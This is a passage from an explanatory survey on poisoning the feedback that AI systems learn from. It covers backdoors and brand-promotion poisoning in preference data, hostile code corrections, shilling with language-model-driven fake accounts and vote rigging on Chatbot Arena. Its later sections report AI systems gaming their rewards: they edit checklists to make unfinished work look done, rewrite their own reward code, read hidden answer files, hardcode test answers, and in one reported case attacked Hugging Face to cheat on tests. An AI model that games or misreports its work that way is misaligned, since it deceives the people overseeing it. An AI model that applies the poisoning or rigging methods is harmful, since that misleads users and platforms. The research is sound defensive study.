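Models also vary widely in how easily they pick up such habits. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train 22 models on data in which 3% of the pairs rewarded promoting a brand or political subject when a prompt ended with a certain everyday sentence. Averaged across four subjects, the attack raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in one model and by less than one point in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others, so size is not a reliable defence.

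The trigger mattered just as much. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla only 6 points more often with the everyday sentence, but 94 points more often with an out-of-place phrase. Fu and colleagues also compared several preference-tuning methods, including rDPO, a version of DPO designed to cope with wrong labels. It reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. rDPO may help with random mistakes, but the wrong labels here were deliberate and all pushed the model in the same direction.

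### Corrections are more powerful than ratings

Programming assistants often collect more than a thumbs-up. When a user edits a suggested piece of code, the provider may store the edited version as an example of what the user wanted. The attacker can therefore write the text that the system learns from, while still using only ordinary functions. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, tested this on two systems that they built from published designs. (The name stands for feedback data injection.)

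One system stores corrected code and adds the four most similar examples to later prompts, so an attack can work without retraining. Researchers submitted 94 corrections that contained hostile instructions or messages, and the system accepted 88. It then retrieved at least one of the accepted corrections for more than half of 340 test requests from other users. Between 0.6% and 8.8% of the requests produced the harmful output the attacker wanted, such as code that loads a malicious file.

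The success rate was low partly because prompts usually contained few hostile examples. An advertisement hidden in the code almost never appeared in the answer when one of the four examples contained it, but appeared about 97% of the time when all four did. An attacker who fills the store with similar corrections could therefore succeed much more often than these averages suggest.

The other system retrains a small code model on each new batch of corrections. The researchers tried to make it suggest an outdated encryption protocol, advertise a rival software library, or install a malicious library with a misspelled name. Each behaviour was triggered by an ordinary piece of code, so it would affect any programmer who wrote that code. Nine hostile samples among 85,082 produced the three behaviours in 69%, 21% and 29% of attempts.

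Sun and colleagues tested how long the effect lasts by poisoning one batch and then training the model on four clean batches. They then tried replacing the last clean batch with a poisoned one. The table gives the range across the three behaviours.

| Share of the batch poisoned | After the poisoned batch | After four clean batches | After poisoning the last batch too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 22% to 79% | 0% | 19% to 67% |
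| 0.1% | 91% to 99% | 0.1% to 3% | 76% to 97% |
| 1% | Nearly 100% | 31% to 96% | 99% to nearly 100% |

They conclude that the attack cannot survive continued training, so the attacker must keep repeating it. That fits the results for the smaller attacks, but when 1% of the batch was poisoned, two of the three behaviours still appeared more than 90% of the time after four clean batches.

The researchers estimate that about ten accounts would be enough to attack a service with 100,000 users who share their data, if every account gives the same amount of feedback. They apply the 0.01% share to the number of users. The estimate is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a model with 350 million parameters, trained on public code that stood in for real corrections. A subscription fee would make the accounts more expensive, though the researchers note that the attacker could resell them afterwards.

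### The number of hostile ratings or their share

Whether a large service is safer than a small one depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed number of ratings or a fixed share of the total. The table compares the two cases, assuming each hostile account gives 20 ratings.

| Ratings used in training | Accounts needed if 100 hostile ratings are enough | Accounts needed if 1% must be hostile |
|---|---|---|
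| 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 million | 5 | 500 |
| 100 million | 5 | 50,000 |

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides the strongest evidence that the number matters. Besides the fine-tuning experiments described above, the researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents worked and 100 did not, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

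These experiments used triggers and ordinary text, not ratings. The result with 100 fake-news items is the closest equivalent for user feedback. Hillel and colleagues likewise found that success depended mainly on the number of hostile items. They suggest that hostile items all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback pushes it in unrelated directions and does little to cancel their effect.

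Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion about PPO, that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the total number. Two training passes over data with 3% poisoned prompts included more poisoned prompts in total than one pass over data with 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. But repeating the same prompts is not the same as adding new ones, and they never changed the amount of clean data, so their test cannot show whether the share or the total matters more.

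The formula from Fu and colleagues has the same limitation. They found that the logarithm of how often a model mentions the promoted subject rises in a straight line with the poisoned share, r. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, with natural logarithms, the fitted line is

log f = 143.37 × r − 7.41.

The frequency, f, roughly quadruples with each additional percentage point of poisoned data, rising from 0.06% with none to 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. By the researchers' formula, a share of 0.1% would raise f only from 0.06% to 0.07%, which casts doubt on their conclusion that even tiny amounts of poisoned data can change a model dramatically. Because the dataset size was fixed, the number of poisoned pairs rose in proportion to their share, so the formula would fit equally well with a count in place of the share, r.

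Both studies that varied the amount of clean data suggest that the number of hostile items matters more than their proportion. But most of the clean data they added had nothing to do with the attack. In the fine-tuning experiments on triggers, the researchers kept the number of correct refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples and added only harmless conversations. In the fake-news experiment, the ordinary feedback was a general collection that probably contained few ratings contradicting the invented stories.

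Honest ratings on the attacked subject should offer more protection. The share of ratings that are hostile should therefore matter on a popular subject, such as the current level of interest rates. On an obscure subject, there may be no honest ratings to counteract 100 hostile ones. Nobody has tested this directly for ratings. A provider could test it by adding honest feedback about the attacked subject and measuring how much is needed to cancel a given number of hostile ratings.

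### Whether filtering would stop it

Providers can reasonably reply that they filter out poor feedback and mix the rest with data from paid annotators before training. Mixing protects against small attacks only if some of the annotators' data covers the same subject as the attack. If none does, protection depends largely on the filter.

The coin-toss attack, as the researchers ran it, looks easy to catch. The prompts are odd, resemble each other and contain the answer that the attacker later upvotes. A provider could ignore ratings on responses that copy a sentence from the prompt. That would also discard some honest ratings, such as those from people who ask a model to choose between two drafts, but the loss would probably be small.

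Filtering by wording is less promising. Hillel and colleagues varied the game, using random digits instead of coins or reversing the order, and the attack on open answers worked slightly better with a mixture of versions than with a single one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes the same difficulty with text planted on the web. Fake conversations with obvious speaker labels are easy to remove, but more natural text without labels still influenced the models.

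Quality filters don't test for malice, so hostile corrections can pass them. Sun and colleagues attacked code systems that rejected code with syntax errors, extremely long lines or too few letters, and their hostile corrections met all of these rules. An attacker can also discover the rules in advance by submitting different kinds of harmless corrections and checking which ones influence the next version of the model. Three published methods for detecting poisoned data did little better, and two of them would have discarded more than a third of a clean batch.

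How a provider uses ratings may matter more than how it filters them. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the prompts used to train the reward model would be reused to train the language model with PPO. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, the attack was less effective when the two models learned from separate data. A provider that uses ratings only to train a reward model, and takes the prompts for later training from elsewhere, would give the attacker fewer chances to link the false answer to a particular question.

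The insecure code attack would be the hardest of the three to filter out. A provider can check whether an animal exists or a stock market crash happened. But code that skips a security check is common in legitimate programs and sometimes appropriate, so a user who gives it a thumbs-up could be as honest as the programming teacher.

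## Fake users and recommender systems

Chatbot providers can choose whether to train on users' ratings. Operators of *recommender systems*, which pick the next video or product for each user, have less choice, because other people's behaviour is their main evidence of what someone will like. Anyone who can open accounts can therefore try to change what other users see. Using fake accounts to promote or demote an item is called *shilling*, and researchers have studied it since the early 2000s.

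### How a recommender infers taste

Most of this research concerns *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what people will like from patterns in what others liked. The data form a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each filled cell holds a star rating or a record of behaviour, such as a click, a purchase or the number of seconds someone spent watching. Most cells are empty, and the system predicts their values.

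Clicks don't reveal what users dislike, so recommenders commonly assume that users prefer the items they clicked to the ones they didn't. The recommenders attacked in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) learn this way. They are trained with the same loss as a reward model, with a clicked item in place of the preferred response and an unclicked one in place of the rejected response. But nobody compared the two items, and the user may never have seen the unclicked one.

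*Matrix factorisation*, one of the most widely studied methods, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the first number stood for action and the second for romance, a user with (1, 0.2) would get a prediction of 4.2 for a film with (4, 1).

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, give the conditions that these numbers satisfy after training. With only one number per user and per item, the condition for an item's number v becomes

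v = Σ(u × r) / (λ + Σu²),

where u is a user's number, r is that user's rating and λ is a small constant that keeps v from growing too large. Both sums include only people who have rated the item, so ratings of other items offer no direct protection.

Suppose ratings run from −2 to 2, the honest ratings average 0, and λ and every u equal 1. Ten fake accounts then give the item the top rating.

| Honest ratings of the item | Predicted rating after the attack |
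|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.04 |

The calculation does not include the total number of users on the platform. In this simplified model, honest feedback on the attacked subject clearly protects better than honest feedback in general, which the experiments on chatbot ratings did not settle.

The same formula works for a user's number, with the sums covering the items that user has rated. A new user has rated few items, so each signal has a large effect on the number.

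### Fake neighbours

An older kind of collaborative filtering predicts a user's rating by averaging the ratings of the most similar users, called *neighbours*. Suppose Anna's five nearest neighbours all gave a film a 2, so the system predicts a 2 for her. An attacker creates three sockpuppets whose other ratings match Anna's better than those of three real neighbours, and each sockpuppet gives the film a 5. They displace those three neighbours, and the prediction becomes

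(2 + 2 + 5 + 5 + 5)/5 = 3.8.

Displacing real neighbours matters as much as adding high ratings. If the system had kept all five of them and added the sockpuppets, the prediction would have been only 3.1.

Researchers call this a *push attack*, and the reverse a *nuke attack*. If all five neighbours had given the film a 4, three sockpuppets that rated it 1 would bring the prediction down to 2.2. (Taking the median would defeat two sockpuppets but not three.)

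The attacker does not need to know Anna's ratings, because the sockpuppets can rate other items, called *fillers*, in ways that resemble many users at once. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual methods. A random attack draws filler ratings from around the average for the whole site, and an average attack draws them from around each item's own average. A bandwagon attack gives top ratings to very popular items, which many real users have also rated. A segmented attack picks items that appeal to one audience.

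These recipes need little information, but they produce accounts that look alike. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) instead treats the choice of fake ratings as an optimisation problem.

### Calculated profiles

Li and colleagues had already done this for matrix factorisation. Their attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and everyone's ratings. The attack starts with random fake profiles, trains the recommender on them together with the real data, and calculates how a small change in each fake rating would help the attacker. It then adjusts those ratings and repeats the process until they stop changing much.

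The attacker can try to make the predictions as wrong as possible, to raise or lower the ratings of particular items, or to promote one item while disturbing the others as little as possible, so that fewer people notice.

On a set of 20 million film ratings, the calculated profiles were more effective than random ones at both spoiling predictions and moving a chosen film's rating. Li and colleagues plot these effects against the percentage of fake profiles instead of quoting a single figure. The most effective version picked at random which films to rate, so a simple statistical test could distinguish its accounts from real ones. A second version also tried to match real users' ratings. It was slightly less effective, but the same test no longer found a significant difference between its accounts and real ones.

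A higher predicted rating helps the attacker only if the item gets onto people's recommendation lists. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) therefore targets the lists directly and estimates which users most influence a given item.

A feedback attacker would rarely have all this information. Li and colleagues defend the assumption as a worst case, adding that an insider could reveal the algorithm and its settings.

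### Fake users driven by language models

Language models can produce varied, plausible fake user accounts without inside information. Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini invent people who would like the target product, then choose, rate and review other products in character. The reviews mentioned features that those products shared with the target, so that a recommender that uses review text might link them to it.

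The team used three Amazon datasets and added fake accounts equal to 5% of the real users. They then measured how often the target appeared in real users' top ten recommendations. The "by chance" column shows how often it would appear in a random list of ten. For the recommender that reads reviews, the random attack also used machine-written reviews.

| Recommender and products | Fake accounts | By chance | Random attack | Language-model users |
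|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only, books | 172 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| Ratings only, car products | 135 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Ratings only, pet supplies | 44 | 1.9% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| Ratings and reviews, books | 172 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Ratings and reviews, car products | 135 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ratings and reviews, pet supplies | 44 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.7% |

The language model helped most with books and car products on the recommender that used only ratings. For pet supplies, a conventional segmented attack did better, at 11.6%. The recommender that also read reviews was much harder to manipulate, with results close to chance for car products and pet supplies.

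Although the share of fake accounts was only 5%, every one of them rated the target. The average book in the data had only about 12 ratings, so 172 fake ones would outnumber the real ones by more than ten to one. This probably explains why even the random attack raised the predicted ratings of the target books by 0.65 points, compared with 0.74 for the language-model users. On a site with 100 million users, 5% would be five million accounts, but the formula for v suggests that an attacker could promote an obscure book there with far fewer.

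Gu and colleagues also found that the promoted item reached the least active fifth of users more often than users in general, as one would expect if each signal matters more when a user has given fewer of them.

In that attack, the fake users acted independently. Nguyen and colleagues added a coordinator, a language model that assigns each fake account a role in each of 18 rounds. Some accounts test whether the platform still counts their actions, some rate ordinary items as cover, some promote the target, and others stay inactive. The coordinator tracks the attack's progress through the recommendations its own accounts receive, so it needs no more access than an ordinary user has.

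On MovieLens-100K, a standard set of film ratings, the attack raised the share of real users with an unpopular film in their top ten recommendations from 0.18% to 4.0%. A random attack reached 0.41% and the best earlier method 1.36%. On Amazon data, the share rose from 0.04% to 1.6%. The team tested fake accounts equal to 0.5% to 3% of the user population. The attack's effect grew steadily with more accounts, but the team does not say which percentage produced the 4.0% result.

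It is less clear how much the coordination helped. When every method used Claude Opus 4.5, the coordinated attack reached 4.2% and the best rival method reached 3.5%, a much smaller lead than in the main results. The attack doesn't need a leading model, since it still reached 2.2% with Gemma 2 2B, a very small open model.

Nguyen and colleagues leave recommenders built on language models to future work. *The Like Trap* (2026) studies a related weakness in language-model agents that find content through a recommender based on likes. Its attack targets these agents and takes account of their known biases, whereas shilling usually tries to promote an item to everyone. Websites increasingly let such agents rate, review and buy things for their owners. A misled agent could therefore spread the manipulation, because the recommender would count the agent's likes as its owner's.

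### How quickly a feed follows its viewer

Researchers also use sockpuppets (fake accounts) to audit recommenders. They give each account a fixed pattern of behaviour and record what the platform shows it, which measures how quickly a real product adapts.

*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest such audit, in which 100,000 sockpuppets each watched 100 political videos for 30 seconds apiece, or 50 minutes in all. The team scored each video from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on the politics of the Twitter users who shared it. After sockpuppets watched left-wing videos, the median video on their homepages scored −0.25, compared with −0.04 after centrist videos and 0.29 after right-wing ones.

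Fifty minutes of viewing was enough to produce a clear difference. But the researchers checked the homepage only after all 100 videos, so most of the shift may have come in the first ten.

They also let the sockpuppets follow YouTube's suggestions for up to 20 videos. The preprint concluded that the suggestions grew more radical, although the average score of the right-wing videos rose only from 0.78 to 0.83 for right-wing accounts. The published version, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity, but it found that a growing proportion of the suggestions came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels.

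TikTok's feed can change even faster. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts, each with its own invented interests. *What Makes TikTok Tick* reports that the app identified most of those interests in under two hours, and that the strongest signals were how long an account watched a video and whether it rewatched or paused it. One account lingered on sad videos. According to 9to5Mac, the app detected this after 224 videos, or about 36 minutes of viewing, and from then on 93% of the videos it showed the account were about sadness or depression.

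TikTok objected that bots do not behave like real users. This is a fair criticism of conclusions about teenagers, whose interests are more mixed, though the feeds of accounts with several interests also narrowed quickly. It matters less for estimating what an attacker could do, because an attacker's accounts would be just as artificial.

Later audits suggest that the rate depends heavily on the kind of feedback. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers searched for videos on a topic, watched them in full, liked them and bookmarked them. In preliminary tests, 25 videos in one day were enough to build a profile. This method produced several strong signals per video, while the Journal's account mostly sent one.

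*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes slower changes. At first, accounts that liked videos on chosen subjects saw a wider range of topics. Their feeds narrowed strongly only after about 1,000 videos. Watching videos had more influence than following their creators. About 36% of the videos matched the account's interests, far below the Journal's 93%, but this audit counted only videos with particular hashtags, so it would have missed others on the same subjects. Earlier audits also proved hard to reproduce, and the paper concludes that their findings soon go out of date, so the 36-minute figure from 2021 may no longer apply.

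Personalisation also varies within an app. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained sockpuppet accounts on partisan channels and found that the order of comments depended on an account's politics only under certain videos.

In all such audits, scrolling through a feed to measure it also changes it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes how to avoid this by requesting an account's next 200 videos without reporting whether anyone had watched them. The researchers also made four copies of an account trained on cooking videos, and all four had feeds statistically indistinguishable from the original's. Auditors could use these methods to treat identical accounts differently and check their feeds after every few videos.

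TikTok tries to block automated accounts, but auditors have managed to keep theirs running. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), most bots watched more than 3,000 videos over about a week.

### Other people's feeds

These audits measure how an account's behaviour changes its own feed. A shilling attacker wants to change other people's feeds, which may respond far more slowly.

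In matrix factorisation, for example, a user's feed depends on that user's numbers, which come from their own behaviour and can change within minutes. Strangers see a video more often only if the video's numbers change, and those come from everyone who has watched it. With the same invented values as before, a new signal has a weight of 1/27 for an account that has watched 25 videos, but only about 1/100,000 for a video with 100,000 viewers. A platform can therefore adapt very quickly to each viewer while giving a single viewer almost no influence on anyone else.

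The YouTube audit may have had effects of this kind that nobody measured. During training, its sockpuppets played 9.9 million videos from a pool of 23,735, an average of about 400 extra plays per video. Haroon and colleagues recorded only what the sockpuppets saw, so the audit cannot show whether real users then saw those videos more often. YouTube may have discounted the plays because the sockpuppets weren't logged in.

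To measure an effect on other people, researchers would need to promote randomly chosen items and watch the feeds of uninvolved accounts. Offline experiments can do this easily. Gu and colleagues picked their target products at random and measured the effect on real users in the data. But offline experiments test a published algorithm retrained on an old dataset, without the fraud checks and many other signals of a live platform.

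### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Votes on a public leaderboard affect everyone who reads it, and researchers can recalculate the ranking exactly. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and picks the better response. The site then reveals the models' names and uses all the votes to fit a Bradley-Terry score to each model.

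To rig the ranking, an attacker first has to recognise which model wrote a response. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the words that models use. With well-chosen prompts, these classifiers identified most target models more than 95% of the time. They then simulated an attacker who votes for the target whenever it seems to be present and otherwise abstains.

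| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker must submit far more prompts than votes because the site picks models at random and the target rarely appears. Moving a model one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, but pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125. This was partly because it already had 77,509 votes, almost four times as many as the second-placed model. Models with few votes are easier to move, as are rarely rated films.

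Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient method. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also help the target. Most simply, the vote can go against the model ranked just above the target. A vote can also help indirectly. If the target usually beats model B, a vote that raises B's score makes those wins count for more, which raises the target's score too.

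The team added 20,000 rigged votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones. Rigging only the target's own contests raised the target by four places on average, while rigging every contest raised it by about ten. Rigging only contests without the target still raised it by five or six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes alongside the rigged ones reduced the gain by only about one place.

These targets started at around 92nd place on average, so the results do not show how far the method would move a model that starts near the top. The attacker also knew the models' names in the main tests. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess the names, the average gain was three to five places, depending on how much voting data the attacker had.

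Both teams reported the problem to Chatbot Arena in 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, checks for malicious users and a filter that discarded votes when a response revealed the model's name. It began adding reCAPTCHA tests and logins while working with Huang and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues estimate the attacker's cost as

(N/m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the classifier,

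where N is the number of actions and m is the number that each account may take. Without defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the total is about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, the 45,000 prompts in the first row of the table would require 450 accounts. If the site also ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier for each one. The researchers put this at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 in total, which a company might still consider worth paying for first place.

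Some rigging would probably survive stricter checks on the votes themselves. When Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted the models' past records, their method still raised the target model at least five places in every setting they tried.

Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because both teams found that an attacker who votes like an ordinary user most of the time is hard to detect.

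If the site identified a group of rigged votes, it could measure their effect by recalculating the scores without them. The effect of a shilling campaign on a live recommender would be harder to measure. Once fake accounts have promoted a video, real people watch it, and their views keep it recommended after the platform has deleted the fake accounts. The platform would have to estimate how many of those people would have found the video anyway, for example by comparing it with similar videos that nobody had promoted.

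## How systems learn to game the feedback they receive

Real clicks can mislead a recommender, just as fake ones can. Any system that improves itself against a measure, such as clicks or ratings, may learn to raise that measure in ways its builders did not intend. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it can happen without an attacker. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an early example in which a program in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race.

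In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a reward model to favour a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score text higher if it mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained with this reward model mentioned such creatures more often. OpenAI then used those models' output to train other models, which began to do the same.

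Reward hacking would save a feedback attacker some work. In the coin-toss attack on ratings, the attacker first had to get the model to write the false answer. If a system searches for high-scoring behaviour, the attacker only has to change what scores highly, and the search will find behaviour that fits. But the attacker has less control over the result, since the search may produce something nobody foresaw.

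### Feedback loops inside the prompt

A model can game feedback even when its weights stay fixed. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose outputs affect the world, which then affects their later outputs. *In-context reward hacking* occurs when such a model pursues a goal over repeated rounds and causes harmful side effects. In the paper's example, an agent assigned to increase Twitter engagement retrieves its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

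Pan and colleagues distinguish two routes. In *output-refinement*, the model revises its output based on how earlier versions did, as with the tweets. In *policy-refinement*, it changes how it approaches the task. For instance, a customer-service agent that had to close as many complaints as possible might start closing them unanswered after its first few replies failed to satisfy anyone.

Even a modest audience preference for controversy can make an agent's tweets much more heated over time. Suppose the agent writes two versions of each tweet, one a point more heated than the last tweet and one a point milder, and keeps whichever gets more engagement. If the heated version wins 60% of the time, the tweets become 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points more heated per round on average, or about ten points after 50 rounds. A test of only the first round would show almost none of this change. Pan and colleagues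 argue that fixed test sets miss the most harmful behaviour because they leave out the effects of feedback.

A reward model can give the feedback instead of users. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) analyses a method that generates responses in sequence and keeps the high-scoring ones in the prompt, where they act as demonstrations for the next. This works well if the reward model is accurate, but if it has a flaw, responses that exploit the flaw stay in the prompt and lead later responses to exploit it too.

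A system's scores keep going up when it games its feedback, so the scores alone will not reveal the gaming. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) measures it by comparing a model's scores with human ones. One language model writes essays, grades them under a separate prompt, and revises them in response to its own comments. Human graders score the same essays by the same criteria. A significant gap between the two sets of scores counts as reward hacking.

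### Reflection uncovers rare behaviour

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model can get this way. They used *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task, sees its reward and tries again with its earlier attempts still in the prompt. After each low score, they also asked the model to reflect on how it could do better. The run ended when the reward passed a threshold.

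The main task involved a checklist of research jobs that the model had not completed. According to the instructions, it was too late to do them, so the only way to earn a high reward was to edit the checklist to make the work look finished. GPT-4o-mini never made this edit in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. GPT-4o made it in 0.2% of single attempts. With reflection, models other than GPT-4o-mini made it in up to 97% of runs, and more capable models tended to need fewer rounds.

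More attempts alone probably can't explain the 2%. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts suggests a true rate of at most about 0.03%, and ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed no more than 0.3% of the time. But the task left no honest way to score well, so these figures indicate what models can discover rather than how often they would cheat if honest work could also earn a high score.

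The hardest task let the model rewrite the code that calculated its own reward. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did this through reflection alone. McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its successful attempts at a series of easier tasks. When those attempts came from runs with reflection, the trained model occasionally rewrote the reward code in two of three repetitions. The model trained on successes from single attempts never did, though two of its three repetitions stopped early because it had produced too few successes to train on.

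Reflection helps a model produce rare responses, which a corrupted reward model can then reward. It could therefore remove an obstacle that Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO faced.

### Newer models and clearer instructions

The same problem can arise when agents repeatedly revise computer code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents optimised either algorithms or code for graphics chips, using the measured performance of each version as feedback. In 73.8% of the graphics-chip cases and 46.8% of the algorithm cases, the agent improved a substitute measure that was easy to compute without improving performance on the real task.

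In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games so that software could record whether a model took them. The models had access to a simulated file system. In single-player games, it contained either a hidden file with the answer or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's instructions, and another let the model insert text into what the opponent read. The table gives the share of three-game sessions in which a model cheated at least once.

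| Model | Read the answer | Exploited the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

How often a model cheats in one way is evidently a poor predictor of how often it cheats in another. Most models also cheated more as the games got harder.

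In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could see all their earlier games. They often played several games before using the answer file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that a model that has found the file no longer has to look for it. A test that ended after one game would have missed most of the cheating.

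When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacking, all five models they tested did it less, but the rate did not fall to zero. Threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under this pressure. Rogero cites less encouraging results from 2025 tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

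It is less clear whether stronger models game feedback more. McKee-Reid and colleagues found that they did, but the studies in Rogero's overview have mixed results. Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, found that more capable models generally hack more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench showed the same general pattern, but with Claude models as the exception, while SpecBench showed less reward hacking in more capable models. Greater capability can still make the consequences worse. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned.

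### When the feedback is false

Feedback can also be wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, had models write programs and revise them over several turns, each time showing them one test the program had failed. For each problem, the researchers swapped the expected answers of two tests, so a correct program would fail both. A separate set of correct tests, hidden from the models, measured whether the programs worked.

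When some of the tests they received were incorrect, all six models got worse as they revised their programs. GPT-5 tended to break its program after an incorrect test and repair it after a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse with each turn, although it had improved steadily when all the tests were correct.

Chen and colleagues classify this as in-context reward hacking, but much of it looks more like misplaced trust. In most of the models, the most common error was reinterpreting the problem so that the false test made sense. Few of them often took the blatant shortcut of writing the expected answer directly into the program. Either error lets an attacker damage a correct program by supplying a false test.

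Reinforcement learning made two small models more prone to these errors. Chen and colleagues then repeated part of the training with false test results mixed in, rewarding the models for programs that passed the correct hidden tests. The table shows how many errors an automatic judge attributed to reward hacking.

| Model | Original model | After reinforcement learning | With false results in training |
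|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

About half of Qwen3's 855 errors were answers written directly into the program, so training had made blatant cheating much more common. The version trained on false results resisted them well. By the last turn of the perturbed tests, the ordinary trained version's accuracy had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%, while the accuracy of the version trained on false results had risen to 50.5%. However, this version did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with correct tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had become too cautious about feedback in general, a side effect one would expect from a lower adaptation rate.

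The false tests in that study were random. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) let an attacker choose the false feedback. Their system was a small model that repeatedly picked one of five options with unknown average payoffs. It learned which was best from the payoffs recorded in its prompt, and the attacker could change the recorded payoff on 40% of turns.

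For example, suppose the best option pays 0.8 on average and the next best pays 0.6. If the attacker subtracts 1 from the best option's payoff on 40% of turns, its apparent average becomes

0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.4,

and the second option looks better. The attacker never has to say which option the model should pick.

Sasnauskas and colleagues measured *regret*, the total payoff lost by not always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would lose about 167 over the 500 turns of their experiment. The model lost 11.5 without an attack and 59.4 with one. Training it against simulated attackers reduced the loss under attack to about 24 and raised the loss without an attack only slightly, to 13.0.

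But an attacker that adapted to the model's choices pushed the loss back up to 88. Training against adaptive attackers brought it down to 37, but the model then had a loss of about 21 when nobody attacked. These models are tiny compared with a chatbot, and an ordinary user could rarely falsify 40% of the feedback in a shared system. Still, the experiment shows that a defence that looks strong at first can be much weaker against an attacker that adapts to it.

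### Learning which users to manipulate

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats gaming within a prompt as the counterpart of reward hacking during training, which can affect all users.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns when its users are easy to please in harmful ways. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. It talked to simulated users, other language models that also rated its responses. The researchers took the best- and worst-rated conversations, trained the model on them with KTO and repeated the process with the new version. They used four settings:

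- In therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but only the model could see the error message.
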